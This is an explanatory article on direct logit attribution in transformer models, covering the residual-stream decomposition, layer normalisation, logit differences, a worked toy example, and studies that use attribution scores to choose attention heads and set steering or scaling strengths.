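# Direct logit attribution scores and their use as intervention strengths in transformer models

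## Transformer components, logits and interventions

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It applies to transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a numerical score, and DLA splits that score into one contribution from each part of the model. Researchers use these contributions to identify the parts behind a given prediction. In a second line of work, researchers edit those parts while the model runs, either to test a hypothesis about them or to change what the model writes. They have to choose how large to make each edit, and the attribution scores seem like a natural guide because they already give one number per part.

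In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Rome is in" to study which parts of a model make it favour "Italy" over the wrong answer "France".

### From prompt to logits

GPT-style models are decoder-only transformers, so the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. For the input "Rome is in", with each word treated as one token, the model first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the token embedding. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters that appears often in this literature, each vector has 1,600 entries.

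The model keeps a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it. A component is anything that adds a vector to the stream. The components that matter here are the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP layers.

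An attention head moves information between positions. At "in", the head computes a weight for each position up to and including "in", and the weights sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes the result through two learned matrices and adds it to the stream at "in". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the output at position $i$ as

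$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector there, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the two matrices. A head with a large weight on "Rome" can in this way carry facts about Rome over to "in". Textbook descriptions stack the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and get the same result as a plain sum of separate head outputs. That identity is what allows anyone to speak of a single head's contribution.

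An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also "feedforward network") processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Each layer of GPT-2 consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers.

The prediction for the next token depends only on the final stream at the last position, here "in". Call that vector $r$, and let $c_i$ be the vector that component $i$ added at that position. Then

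$$r = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n .$$

There is no approximation in this. The trouble starts one step later, with the final layer normalisation, which rescales $r$ to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)} + b .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $r$, $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Llama 2 and many other models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square.) Elhage and colleagues point out that nearly all of this is easy to account for, since subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation and an analyst can fold $\gamma$ and $b$ into the matrix that comes next. The exception is the division by $\sigma(r)$, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so enlarging one component changes the divisor for all the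 others too. The usual remedy is frozen normalisation, which keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the original run and so makes every component's effect on the output scores linear. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do this explicitly in *The Hydra Effect*.

The last matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_w$ with the normalised stream (plus a constant, in some models) is the logit of that token, $z_w$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

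$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} .$$

### Why researchers track a logit difference

Adding a constant $k$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and every term in the denominator of the softmax gain the same factor $e^k$, which cancels. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues note, and the statement "this head added 1 to the logit of Italy" means little by itself. The head may have added 1 to all fifty thousand logits, which would not change the probabilities.

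The logit difference $z_{\text{Italy}} - z_{\text{France}}$ does not change when all logits shift together, and it equals $\log(p_{\text{Italy}}/p_{\text{France}})$. If the two logits are 14 and 12, "Italy" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "France", whatever the other tokens' logits are. The subtraction also cancels effects that are irrelevant to analyzing this prompt, such as that of a head that raises the logits of all country names equally after "in".

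*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the main reason to track a logit difference rather than the probability of "Italy". Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so the same component would look trivial on one prompt and decisive on another. A logit difference is close to linear in the residual stream, so a vector added to the stream adds a definite amount to the difference.

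The choice of measure affects findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual recall and found that the last token of the sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Logit difference can mislead because it increases when either the "Italy" logit rises or the "France" logit falls. An edit that merely damages a model that favoured "France" can therefore look like one that helps "Italy". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. A single rival token is enough for "Rome is in", but some researchers use an average instead. McGrath and colleagues subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary, while *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer to multiple-choice questions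 with the mean of the four options.

### Four edits

Ablation replaces a component's output with a vector that carries no information about the prompt, either all zeros or the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation (any vector the model computes during a run).

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on a different prompt. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model runs on "Paris is in" and the output of one MLP layer is saved. When the model then runs on "Rome is in" with the saved vector in place of that layer's output, its prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". Because the two prompts differ only in the city, the patch preserves what the layer contributes to grammar, which zero ablation would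 remove. Patching the Paris vector into the Rome run tests whether the layer's original output was necessary for "Italy", and patching the Rome vector into the Paris run tests whether that output is sufficient to produce "Italy". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If two components are redundant, replacing either one changes little, though each is sufficient alone.

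Scaling multiplies a component's output by a number, which preserves the output's direction if the number is positive and reverses it if the number is negative. Stoehr and colleagues use a multiplier of the form $1 + \beta a_i$, where $a_i$ is specific to component $i$ and $\beta$ is one strength shared by all components. At $\beta = 0$ every multiplier is 1, so the model runs as usual.

A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter multiplies by a chosen coefficient and adds to a model's activations to change what the model writes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) builds one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer. It treats the coefficient as the strength of the intervention and picks it by search. Newer work such as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also separates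 the direction of the edit, which the vector sets, from its size, which is set by scaling the vector.

Each of these edits is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream, so they are easy to compare. In the table, $\bar c_i$ is the component's average output, $c_i'$ is its output on the other prompt, $v$ is a steering vector and $k$ is its coefficient.

| Edit | Vector added | What fixes the size |
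|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $-c_i$ | the definition |
| Mean ablation | $\bar c_i - c_i$ | the dataset |
| Activation patching | $c_i' - c_i$ | the other prompt |
| Scaling | $\beta a_i c_i$ | the experimenter's $\beta a_i$ |
| Steering vector | $k v$ | the experimenter's $k$ |

Zero ablation is thus the special case of scaling with $\beta a_i = -1$. Scaling is steering along the direction of the component's own output. Ablation and patching determine the size of the change, but scaling and steering require a separately specified number, the intervention strength.

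### Direct and total effect

An edit to a component can reach the output by two kinds of path. *Successor Heads* (2023) draws them with three nodes, a head, the components downstream of it, and the output:

```
component ----------------------> output    (direct path)
component --> later components --> output    (indirect path)
```

The total effect of an edit is the change in the output when all later components recompute their own outputs from the altered stream. The direct effect is the change when they do not, that is, when every other component keeps the output it had in the original run. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, with $Y$ for the logit difference and "do" for an edit that sets a value by force,

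$$\text{total} = Y(\mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i')) - Y,$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(\mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i',\ \text{all other components as before})) - Y .$$

Measuring a total effect requires rerunning the rest of the model. The direct effect takes much less computation, since it can be measured by subtracting $c_i$ from $r$ and adding $c_i'$ just before the final layer normalisation, then computing the logits. Under frozen normalisation, the direct effect of zero ablation is the negative of the component's DLA score.

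The two effects can differ greatly. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so only a component that adds its output at the last position has a direct effect on the next token. Suppose an MLP layer retrieves Rome's country at the position of "Rome". Its direct effect on the token after "in" is zero, but without it, later heads might have no country information to move to the last position, and "Italy" could become an unlikely prediction.

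Ablating a head can also lower a logit by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components must have made up the remaining 0.3.

### From score to strength

Researchers mostly treat locating important model components and changing them as separate steps. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists a localising method and a steering method in separate columns for each paper it covers. A researcher who has found an important attention head with DLA still has to choose an intervention strength, typically by trying several.

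Using DLA scores as the strengths $a_i$ would conveniently skip that step. If DLA assigns one head 3 logits in favour of "Italy" and another 0.5, this would multiply the first head's output by 4 and the second's by 1.5, with $\beta = 1$. The definitions so far don't guarantee that these amounts are sensible, or even that the first head should change more than the second, because a score measures how much a component contributed to a prediction, while a strength sets how much to change that component. Stoehr and colleagues said it was unclear whether attribution scores are informative for steering, and tested them as multipliers.

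## How direct logit attribution scores a component

On the prompt "Rome is in", a component's DLA score is how much its output adds to the logit for "Italy" minus the logit for "France". Scoring every component takes one run of the model and one dot product per component, and doesn't require editing the model or choosing a second prompt.

### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

Both logits are dot products with the same normalised stream. Their difference is therefore a dot product with that stream too, taken with the answer direction $\delta = u_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{France}}$:

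$$z_{\text{Italy}} - z_{\text{France}} = \delta \cdot \mathrm{LN}(r) + k .$$

Some models add a constant to each token's logit, and $k$ is the difference between the constants for the two tokens being compared. In models without such constants, $k$ is zero.

The next step puts the sum of component outputs in place of $r$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction of the mean splits up along with everything else:

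$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{LN}(r) = \delta \cdot \left( \gamma \odot \frac{\sum_i \left(c_i - \mu(c_i)\right)}{\sigma(r)} \right) + \delta \cdot b .$$

Under frozen normalisation, $\sigma(r)$ is a plain number. The learned vector $\gamma$, called the gain, multiplies the stream entry by entry just before the dot product, and the result is the same if it multiplies the entries of the answer direction instead. Researchers call this move folding in the gain. With $w = \gamma \odot \delta$, the score of component $i$ is

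$$d_i = \frac{w \cdot \left(c_i - \mu(c_i)\right)}{\sigma(r)} ,$$

and the logit difference is

$$z_{\text{Italy}} - z_{\text{France}} = \sum_i d_i + \delta \cdot b + k .$$

For a model with RMSNorm, the mean and the $b$ term drop out and the root mean square takes the place of $\sigma$.

The last two terms belong to no component and are the same on every prompt. The layers usually contain more constants, because an attention layer adds a learned bias vector to its heads' outputs. TransformerLens, a Python library for interpretability work, puts the accumulated biases in their own row, next to the rows for the heads, the MLP layers and the embeddings, as shown in its source listing *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026). Without that row, the scores don't quite add up to the logit difference. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that these biases carry no information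 about the input, so it makes sense to list them separately.

The sum above is exact on the original run, because $\sigma(r)$ is the true scale there. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls the step with $\sigma$ a "fixed-scale approximation", and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) likewise treats the final normalisation as a fixed linear map. But the approximation enters when someone reads $d_i$ as the amount by which the logit difference would fall without component $i$, because removing the component would also change $\sigma$.

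### A worked example

A toy model has vectors with four entries, a gain of $\gamma = (1, 1, 2, 1)$, and no biases or other constants. Its unembedding vectors are $u_{\text{Italy}} = (2, 1, 0, 0)$ and $u_{\text{France}} = (0, 1, 1, 0)$, so the answer direction is $\delta = (2, 0, -1, 0)$. Multiplying $\delta$ by the gain entry by entry gives $w = (2, 0, -2, 0)$.

Four components add vectors at the last position. The entries of each vector sum to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing.

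| Component | Output $c_i$ | Score for "Italy" alone | Score for "France" alone | DLA score $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 1, −2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Head A | (4, 0, −2, −2) | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Head B | (−2, 1, 1, 0) | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| MLP layer | (0, 0, −2, 2) | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Sum | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The bottom row holds the final stream, $r = (2, 2, -2, -2)$. Its entries have mean 0 and mean square 4, so $\sigma(r) = 2$. For head A the dot product is $2 \cdot 4 + (-2)(-2) = 12$, and dividing it by $\sigma(r)$ gives a score of 6.

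A forward pass through the toy model confirms the total. Normalising $r$ gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, and multiplying by the gain gives $(1, 1, -2, -1)$. The logits are 3 for "Italy" and −1 for "France", a difference of 4, which makes "Italy" about 55 times as probable as "France".

The example also shows the size of the approximation error. Deleting head A's output while holding $\sigma$ at 2 lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2, a fall of exactly 6. But the remaining stream is $(-2, 2, 0, 0)$, whose standard deviation is only $\sqrt{2}$. With the scale recomputed, the logit difference is about −2.8, a fall of about 6.8. The toy model has no later layers that could react to the deletion, so the whole gap comes from the normalisation.

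### Scores that cancel

Head A's score of 6 is larger than the total of 4. The positive scores in the table add up to 8 and the negative ones to −4, and their sum is the model's preference between the two countries. Dividing a score by the total therefore doesn't give an ordinary share, since head A would get 150% of the credit. If the model were undecided, the total would be zero, but individual scores could still be large, such as +10 for one head and −10 for another.

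Real models show the same pattern. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, and splits that word's logit between the attention and MLP layers. When the model avoided the word, the MLP layers added 9.7 to its logit and the attention layers subtracted 1.2. When the model used it, the MLP layers added 12.4 and the attention layers subtracted 0.8. An analyst who looked only at the attention layers would conclude that the instruction had worked in both cases, because attention lowered the word's logit each time.

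Averaging over prompts can similarly hide contributions. If a component adds 5 logits on one prompt and subtracts 5 on the next, its average contribution is zero. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) avoids this by averaging absolute values. It applies DLA to 50 small transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 (the rank is a whole number that measures how many rational solutions a curve's equation has). The second-layer MLP had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first-layer MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head. These ratios show which component moves the output most, but not in which direction.

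### One logit or the difference of two

The two middle columns of the table contain raw-logit scores, which come from projecting onto one token's unembedding vector instead of the answer direction. Subtracting the "France" column from the "Italy" column gives the DLA score, but either column alone can be misleading. The embedding has a positive score for "Italy" but a larger one for "France", so it reduces the lead of "Italy". The MLP layer has a score of zero for "Italy" and would look irrelevant in an analysis of that token alone, but it adds 2 logits to the lead by lowering the "France" logit.

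Raw scores also include any amount that a component adds equally to every logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* removes this shared amount by subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target token's unembedding vector. Logit differences don't require this correction because the shared amount cancels.

A head that raises the logits of all country names equally scores zero on the logit difference, even if the model could hardly answer "Italy" without it. The difference is the better score for explaining why the model answers "Italy" rather than "France". The raw score is better for explaining why it answers "Italy" at all, preferably after subtracting the average score over the vocabulary.

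### Splitting a head by source position

An attention layer's term in the sum splits exactly into one term per head, because the heads' outputs simply add. A head's term splits further. Its output at the last position, $T$, is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its score is one as well:

$$d_h = \sum_{j \le T} A_{Tj} \, \frac{w \cdot \left(v_j - \mu(v_j)\right)}{\sigma(r)} , \qquad v_j = x_j W_V W_O .$$

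Here $A_{Tj}$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, and $x_j$ is the vector it reads there (after the normalisation at the start of the head's own layer). Suppose head A in the toy model attends to "Rome", "is" and "in" with weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the vectors it reads from them would contribute 8, 2 and 1 logits at an attention weight of 1. Then "Rome" contributes 5.6 of the head's score of 6, and the other two words contribute 0.2 each.

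In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) used this split to sort the heads of Pythia-2.8b on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They called a head a subject head if its average score from the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") was more than ten times its average score from the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"). Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and the heads in between were mixed. The relation heads raised the logits of many countries, mostly regardless of the subject. Some subject heads raised facts that the prompt didn't ask for. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still added a good deal to the logit of "basketball". The right answer scored highest because several such contributions all raised it. Without the split, a mixed head would have had a single score that didn't show its two separate sources.

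*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same decomposition, with one term for each layer, head and source position, but its derivation omits layer normalisation.

The split shows which positions the head read from, but the information may have originated elsewhere. Earlier layers may already have copied facts about the subject onto the relation's tokens, and Chughtai and colleagues warn that this can become more misleading as the context gets longer. The formula also treats the attention weights as given, so it attributes 5.6 logits to "Rome" but none to the components that caused the head to attend to "Rome".

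### Why only the last position counts

The sum for $r$ includes only outputs at the last position, because the model's final steps process each position separately. The final stream at "Rome" predicts the word after "Rome", so an output at that position has a direct path to that prediction but not to the prediction of the word after "in".

Software can obscure which position a score applies to. In a TransformerLens example, the prompt is "Why did the chicken cross the" and the answer is "road". The function returns seven scores per component, one for each token position, including the start token that the library adds. Only the seventh measures the component's contribution to "road" as the next word after the full prompt. The third measures its contribution to "road" as the next word after "Why did".

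Even at the last position, the score measures only the direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $a$ is one head's output and $R(a)$ represents all later computation. DLA keeps only the first term, $W_U a$.

### The unit of the score

A DLA score is in logits, and the scale of logits varies from model to model. For example, a second toy model might differ from the first only in having unembedding vectors twice as long. It would rank the tokens in the same order, but its distribution would be sharper. The logit difference between the two countries would grow from 4 to 8, making "Italy" about 3,000 times as probable as "France" instead of 55 times. All the scores would double too, so head A would now have a score of 12, even though its output vector is the same.

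This matters for using the scores as intervention strengths, because a multiplier has no unit. Halving head A's output is the same edit in both models, but computing the multiplier from the score would make the change twice as large in the second model, for reasons unrelated to the head.

The problem also occurs within a single model, in a milder form. The scale $\sigma(r)$ differs between prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues noticed some variation in their scores for this reason. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which looks for heads that fetch information from earlier in a text, reports that the scale hardly affects the ranking of heads within one generation step but changes the size of their scores between steps. Rankings on a single prompt are therefore more reliable than comparisons of magnitude across prompts, which are in turn more reliable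 than comparisons of magnitude across models.

### The logit lens and the first circuits

DLA grew out of a simpler technique, the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final steps to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a full set of logits for every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right general kind, and the later ones approached the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in the stream. A follow-up notebook in 2021 showed the contributions of attention and MLP blocks separately, which is close to DLA.

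The logit lens measures the running total after each layer, while DLA measures what each component added to the final total. TransformerLens also recomputes the normalisation scale for each intermediate stream when it applies the lens, but uses the same stored scale for every component in DLA. Subtracting one layer's lens reading from the next layer's therefore doesn't give the later layer's DLA score.

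*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions from the intermediate layers of some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. One reason is that layers may represent the same feature in different ways. The DLA sum still holds because it decomposes the final stream, whatever the intermediate streams look like, but the scores of early components become harder to interpret. If an early layer's output is in a form that only later layers can use, its projection on the answer direction may be mostly accidental.

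In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra behind DLA by expanding a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs into a sum of paths from input token to output logits. Each head has one path, and one more runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding. This direct path depends only on the current token, so it can learn at most which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The number of paths grows rapidly in deeper models. DLA avoids tracing them all by taking each component's output as given and following only its direct path to the logits.

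In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a complete behaviour in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The behaviour was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one.

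Only a few of the 144 heads had a large direct effect on this difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised it (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues called them name-mover heads because they attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Their average attention to the correct name was 0.59. To test the copying, the researchers passed names through each head's matrices and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the difference by reducing the logits of the names they attended to. These negative name movers are a natural instance of the cancellation in the toy example. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it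 is wrong.

Later papers often cite this work as a source of DLA, but its main measurement was a related method called path patching. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other attention head. Later MLP layers could still respond to the change, so "direct" had a wider meaning than it has in DLA. The researchers used the projection on unembedding vectors as a check. Across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They acknowledged in a footnote that these dot products are not properly scaled, because they ignore the final layer normalisation.

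Chughtai and colleagues object that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" isolates how the model picks the right name but leaves out how it knows that a name should come next. Results from GPT-2 Small support this objection. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%, so much of the remaining probability must have gone to words that the logit difference ignores. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because earlier work had mapped the heads involved.

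### DLA in a Sudoku model

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) used DLA alongside ablation in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Each of its 729 main tokens stands for placing one digit in one cell. The model filled in 97.5% of unseen grids correctly.

Many heads in the middle layers attended to one region of the grid, such as a box or a group of columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow projected the heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors to see which placements' logits they raised or lowered. One head that attended to three neighbouring columns lowered the logits for a digit in any column that already contained it and raised them in columns where it was missing, so it seemed to enforce the Sudoku rule against repeating a digit in a column. The researchers then replaced the outputs of three such heads,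 one at a time, with their averages over other puzzles. This confirmed what the scores had suggested, as the logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own region and fell slightly in a comparable region.

The last MLP layer has 91 neurons that become active when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell. Projecting their output weights onto the logits gave an average boost of 3.00 to placements in that cell and almost nothing to placements elsewhere. Replacing the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4. The first figure comes from the weights alone and leaves out how strongly a neuron was active, so the two figures don't conflict.

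A careless choice of answer direction could miss the effect of these neurons. They raise the logits of all nine digits in their cell by nearly the same amount, and earlier layers have already put the correct digit ahead of the other eight. A logit difference between two digits in the same cell would have given the neurons a score of about zero, although ablating them cut the probability of the correct placement by 0.59.

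### Another procedure under the same name

The term "direct logit attribution" (DLA) sometimes refers to a different method from the one derived here. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) study a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads a set of data points and writes a formula that fits them. Their section on DLA describes patching out one component at a time and recording how much the logit of a symbol such as "sin" changes. They then patched out all the components and restored them in order of measured effect. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model didn't work again until nearly all of them were restored. The paper concludes that DLA is poorly suited to finding the components that cause a behaviour.

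However, they measured the total effect of ablating single components. DLA in the sense used here could not have been applied to the components they searched, which are all in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the data. The encoder's outputs reach the logits only through the decoder, the half that writes the formula, so encoder components make no direct contribution to the logits for DLA to score. The negative result is evidence against ranking components by one-at-a-time ablation in that model, but it does not show how well DLA scores would do.

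## Using the scores to find components and setting the strength separately

Researchers can get an intervention strength from DLA scores in three ways. They can use the scores only to choose components and then find a strength by trial, learn the strengths by optimisation, or define the score as the effect of a particular edit, which fixes the strength in advance. Stoehr and colleagues describe the scaling experiments before theirs as taking the first approach, identifying components in one step and scaling them in another.

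Using DLA scores to choose the heads and setting the strength separately has practical advantages. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads, so trying ten multipliers on each would take 3,840 edited runs per prompt, while DLA scores all the heads in one unedited run. A ranking is also more robust than a multiplier computed from a score, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the model's logits. Mistakes in the ranking do little harm, because researchers can drop a high-scoring head if editing it hardly changes the output. Once the list of heads is short, they have only one or two numbers to tune when setting the strength.

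### A memory head in Pythia-1.4B

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that contradict what they learned in training. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. The model can give the in-context answer, London, or the memorised answer, Warsaw. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with wrong capitals. Without any edit, Pythia-1.4B gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorised one 43% of the time.

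The researchers scored all 384 heads on 200 prompts. The model had followed the prompt on half of these and its memory on the other half. Each head's score was its contribution to the logit difference between the two cities. The scores varied between prompts, ranging from −10 to 4 in a sample of 20, but some heads favoured the same kind of answer fairly consistently.

Yu and colleagues then multiplied the value vectors of each candidate head by a range of numbers. (A head's value vector for position $j$ is $x_j W_V$, and multiplying all of these vectors by the same number multiplies the head's output by that number.) They kept the head and multiplier that changed the most answers in the intended direction. They therefore used DLA only to shortlist heads, and chose the final head and the strength through trial edits on the same 200 prompts.

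Head 15.7, which Yu and colleagues call a memory head, worked best for suppressing memorised answers. Stoehr and colleagues later replicated the analysis and compared it with learned multipliers. They count from one, so they call this head layer 16, head 8. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 flipped 86% of the tuning examples from the memorised answer to the in-context one. In the notation $1 + \beta a_i$, this means $\beta a_i = -1.7$. This multiplier reverses the head's output at 70% of its original size, whereas a multiplier of zero would delete it.

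On the full set of prompts, the edit raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. It's not entirely clear which multiplier produced these figures, because the title of an appendix figure gives −1.5 for the same head. Similar titles give −2.8 for the memory head of Pythia-2.8B and −6.8 for that of GPT-2 XL, so the strength used in one model doesn't reliably indicate what another needs.

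Pushing the model towards memorised answers was much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The researchers had searched for the best multiplier, and the appendix lists 1.5 for this edit, so larger multipliers presumably did no better. Amplifying a head that favoured the in-context answer raised the share of in-context answers by just 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention edits alone may not be enough to promote memorised facts, because earlier work linked these facts to the MLP layers.

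The successful edit also changed how the model began its answers, which could not be predicted from the scores. The number of outputs beginning with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those after the edit went on to give the in-context city. Before the edit, the model had often just repeated the country's name. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the new opening, whose effect can't be measured by comparing "London" with "Warsaw".

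The result didn't carry over to other kinds of facts. Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and multipliers to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, and both memorised and in-context answers became rarer while invalid ones became more common. They attribute this to the head's weights, which mostly promote geographical words. But they did no new tuning on CounterFact, so the failure could be due to the wrong head, the wrong multiplier or both.

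### Two heads and a multiplier of five

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) had more success in the difficult direction. They built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small preferred the false answer, "Google", to the true one, "Apple", in 96% of cases.

The researchers projected each head's output at the last position onto the two answers and compared the results. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the contributions that favoured the true answer. Wang and colleagues had called these heads negative name movers. They do much the same job here, attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, with little effect on the logit for "Apple". Ablating both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

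Ortu and colleagues intervened by multiplying one attention weight in each head, the weight from the last position to the false answer. They did this after the softmax that makes the weights sum to one, so the other weights did not change. When a head's score is written as a sum over source positions, this scales only the term for the false answer's position. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 gave the most true answers, raising their share from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, applying the same multiplier to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

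Ortu and colleagues offer several possible reasons why they succeeded where Yu and colleagues struggled, including a broader set of topics, different prompts and a more targeted edit. The direction of the edit may matter too. Amplifying heads 10.7 and 11.10 makes the model suppress the false answer more strongly, whereas Yu and colleagues tried to amplify a head that promotes the true one.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they used small models in which a few heads stood out. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. If many heads share the relevant computation, testing a shortlist one head at a time becomes less practical.

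### V-Steer

V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, was designed for larger models and edits many heads at once. It addresses conflicts between the developer's system message and the user's message, which is supposed to have lower priority. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five, and models often follow the user in such conflicts.

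The method needs to know which tokens hold the two conflicting instructions. Call the privileged span $P$ and the lower-priority span $Q$. V-Steer then takes four steps:

1. It runs the model once over the prompt. This prefill pass stores the value vectors of every head in a cache, which the model reads again for each token it writes.
2. It takes the token $\hat y$ that the model ranks highest as the start of its answer, and computes how much each head adds to that token's logit from each span.
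3. It selects every head in which the contribution from $Q$ exceeds the contribution from $P$ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$.
4. In the selected heads, it multiplies the cached value vectors of $P$ by 3.5 and those of $Q$ by 0.25. The model then writes its answer from the edited cache.

With $A_{Tj}$ and $v_j$ as before, the contribution of span $P$ through head $h$ is

$$s_h(P) = \sum_{j \in P} A_{Tj}\,(u_{\hat y} \cdot v_j),$$

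and the selection rule is

$$s_h(Q) > s_h(P) + \varepsilon .$$

These are raw-logit scores. In many newer models, groups of heads share value vectors, so V-Steer edits the whole group if the rule selects any of its heads.

Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight after the softmax. Multiplying the value vector instead has the same effect on the head's output, but it is faster. Fast implementations of attention never build the full table of attention weights, so editing the weights requires a slower implementation. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention steering took 24.7 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.4 for V-Steer and 10.3 for the unedited model.

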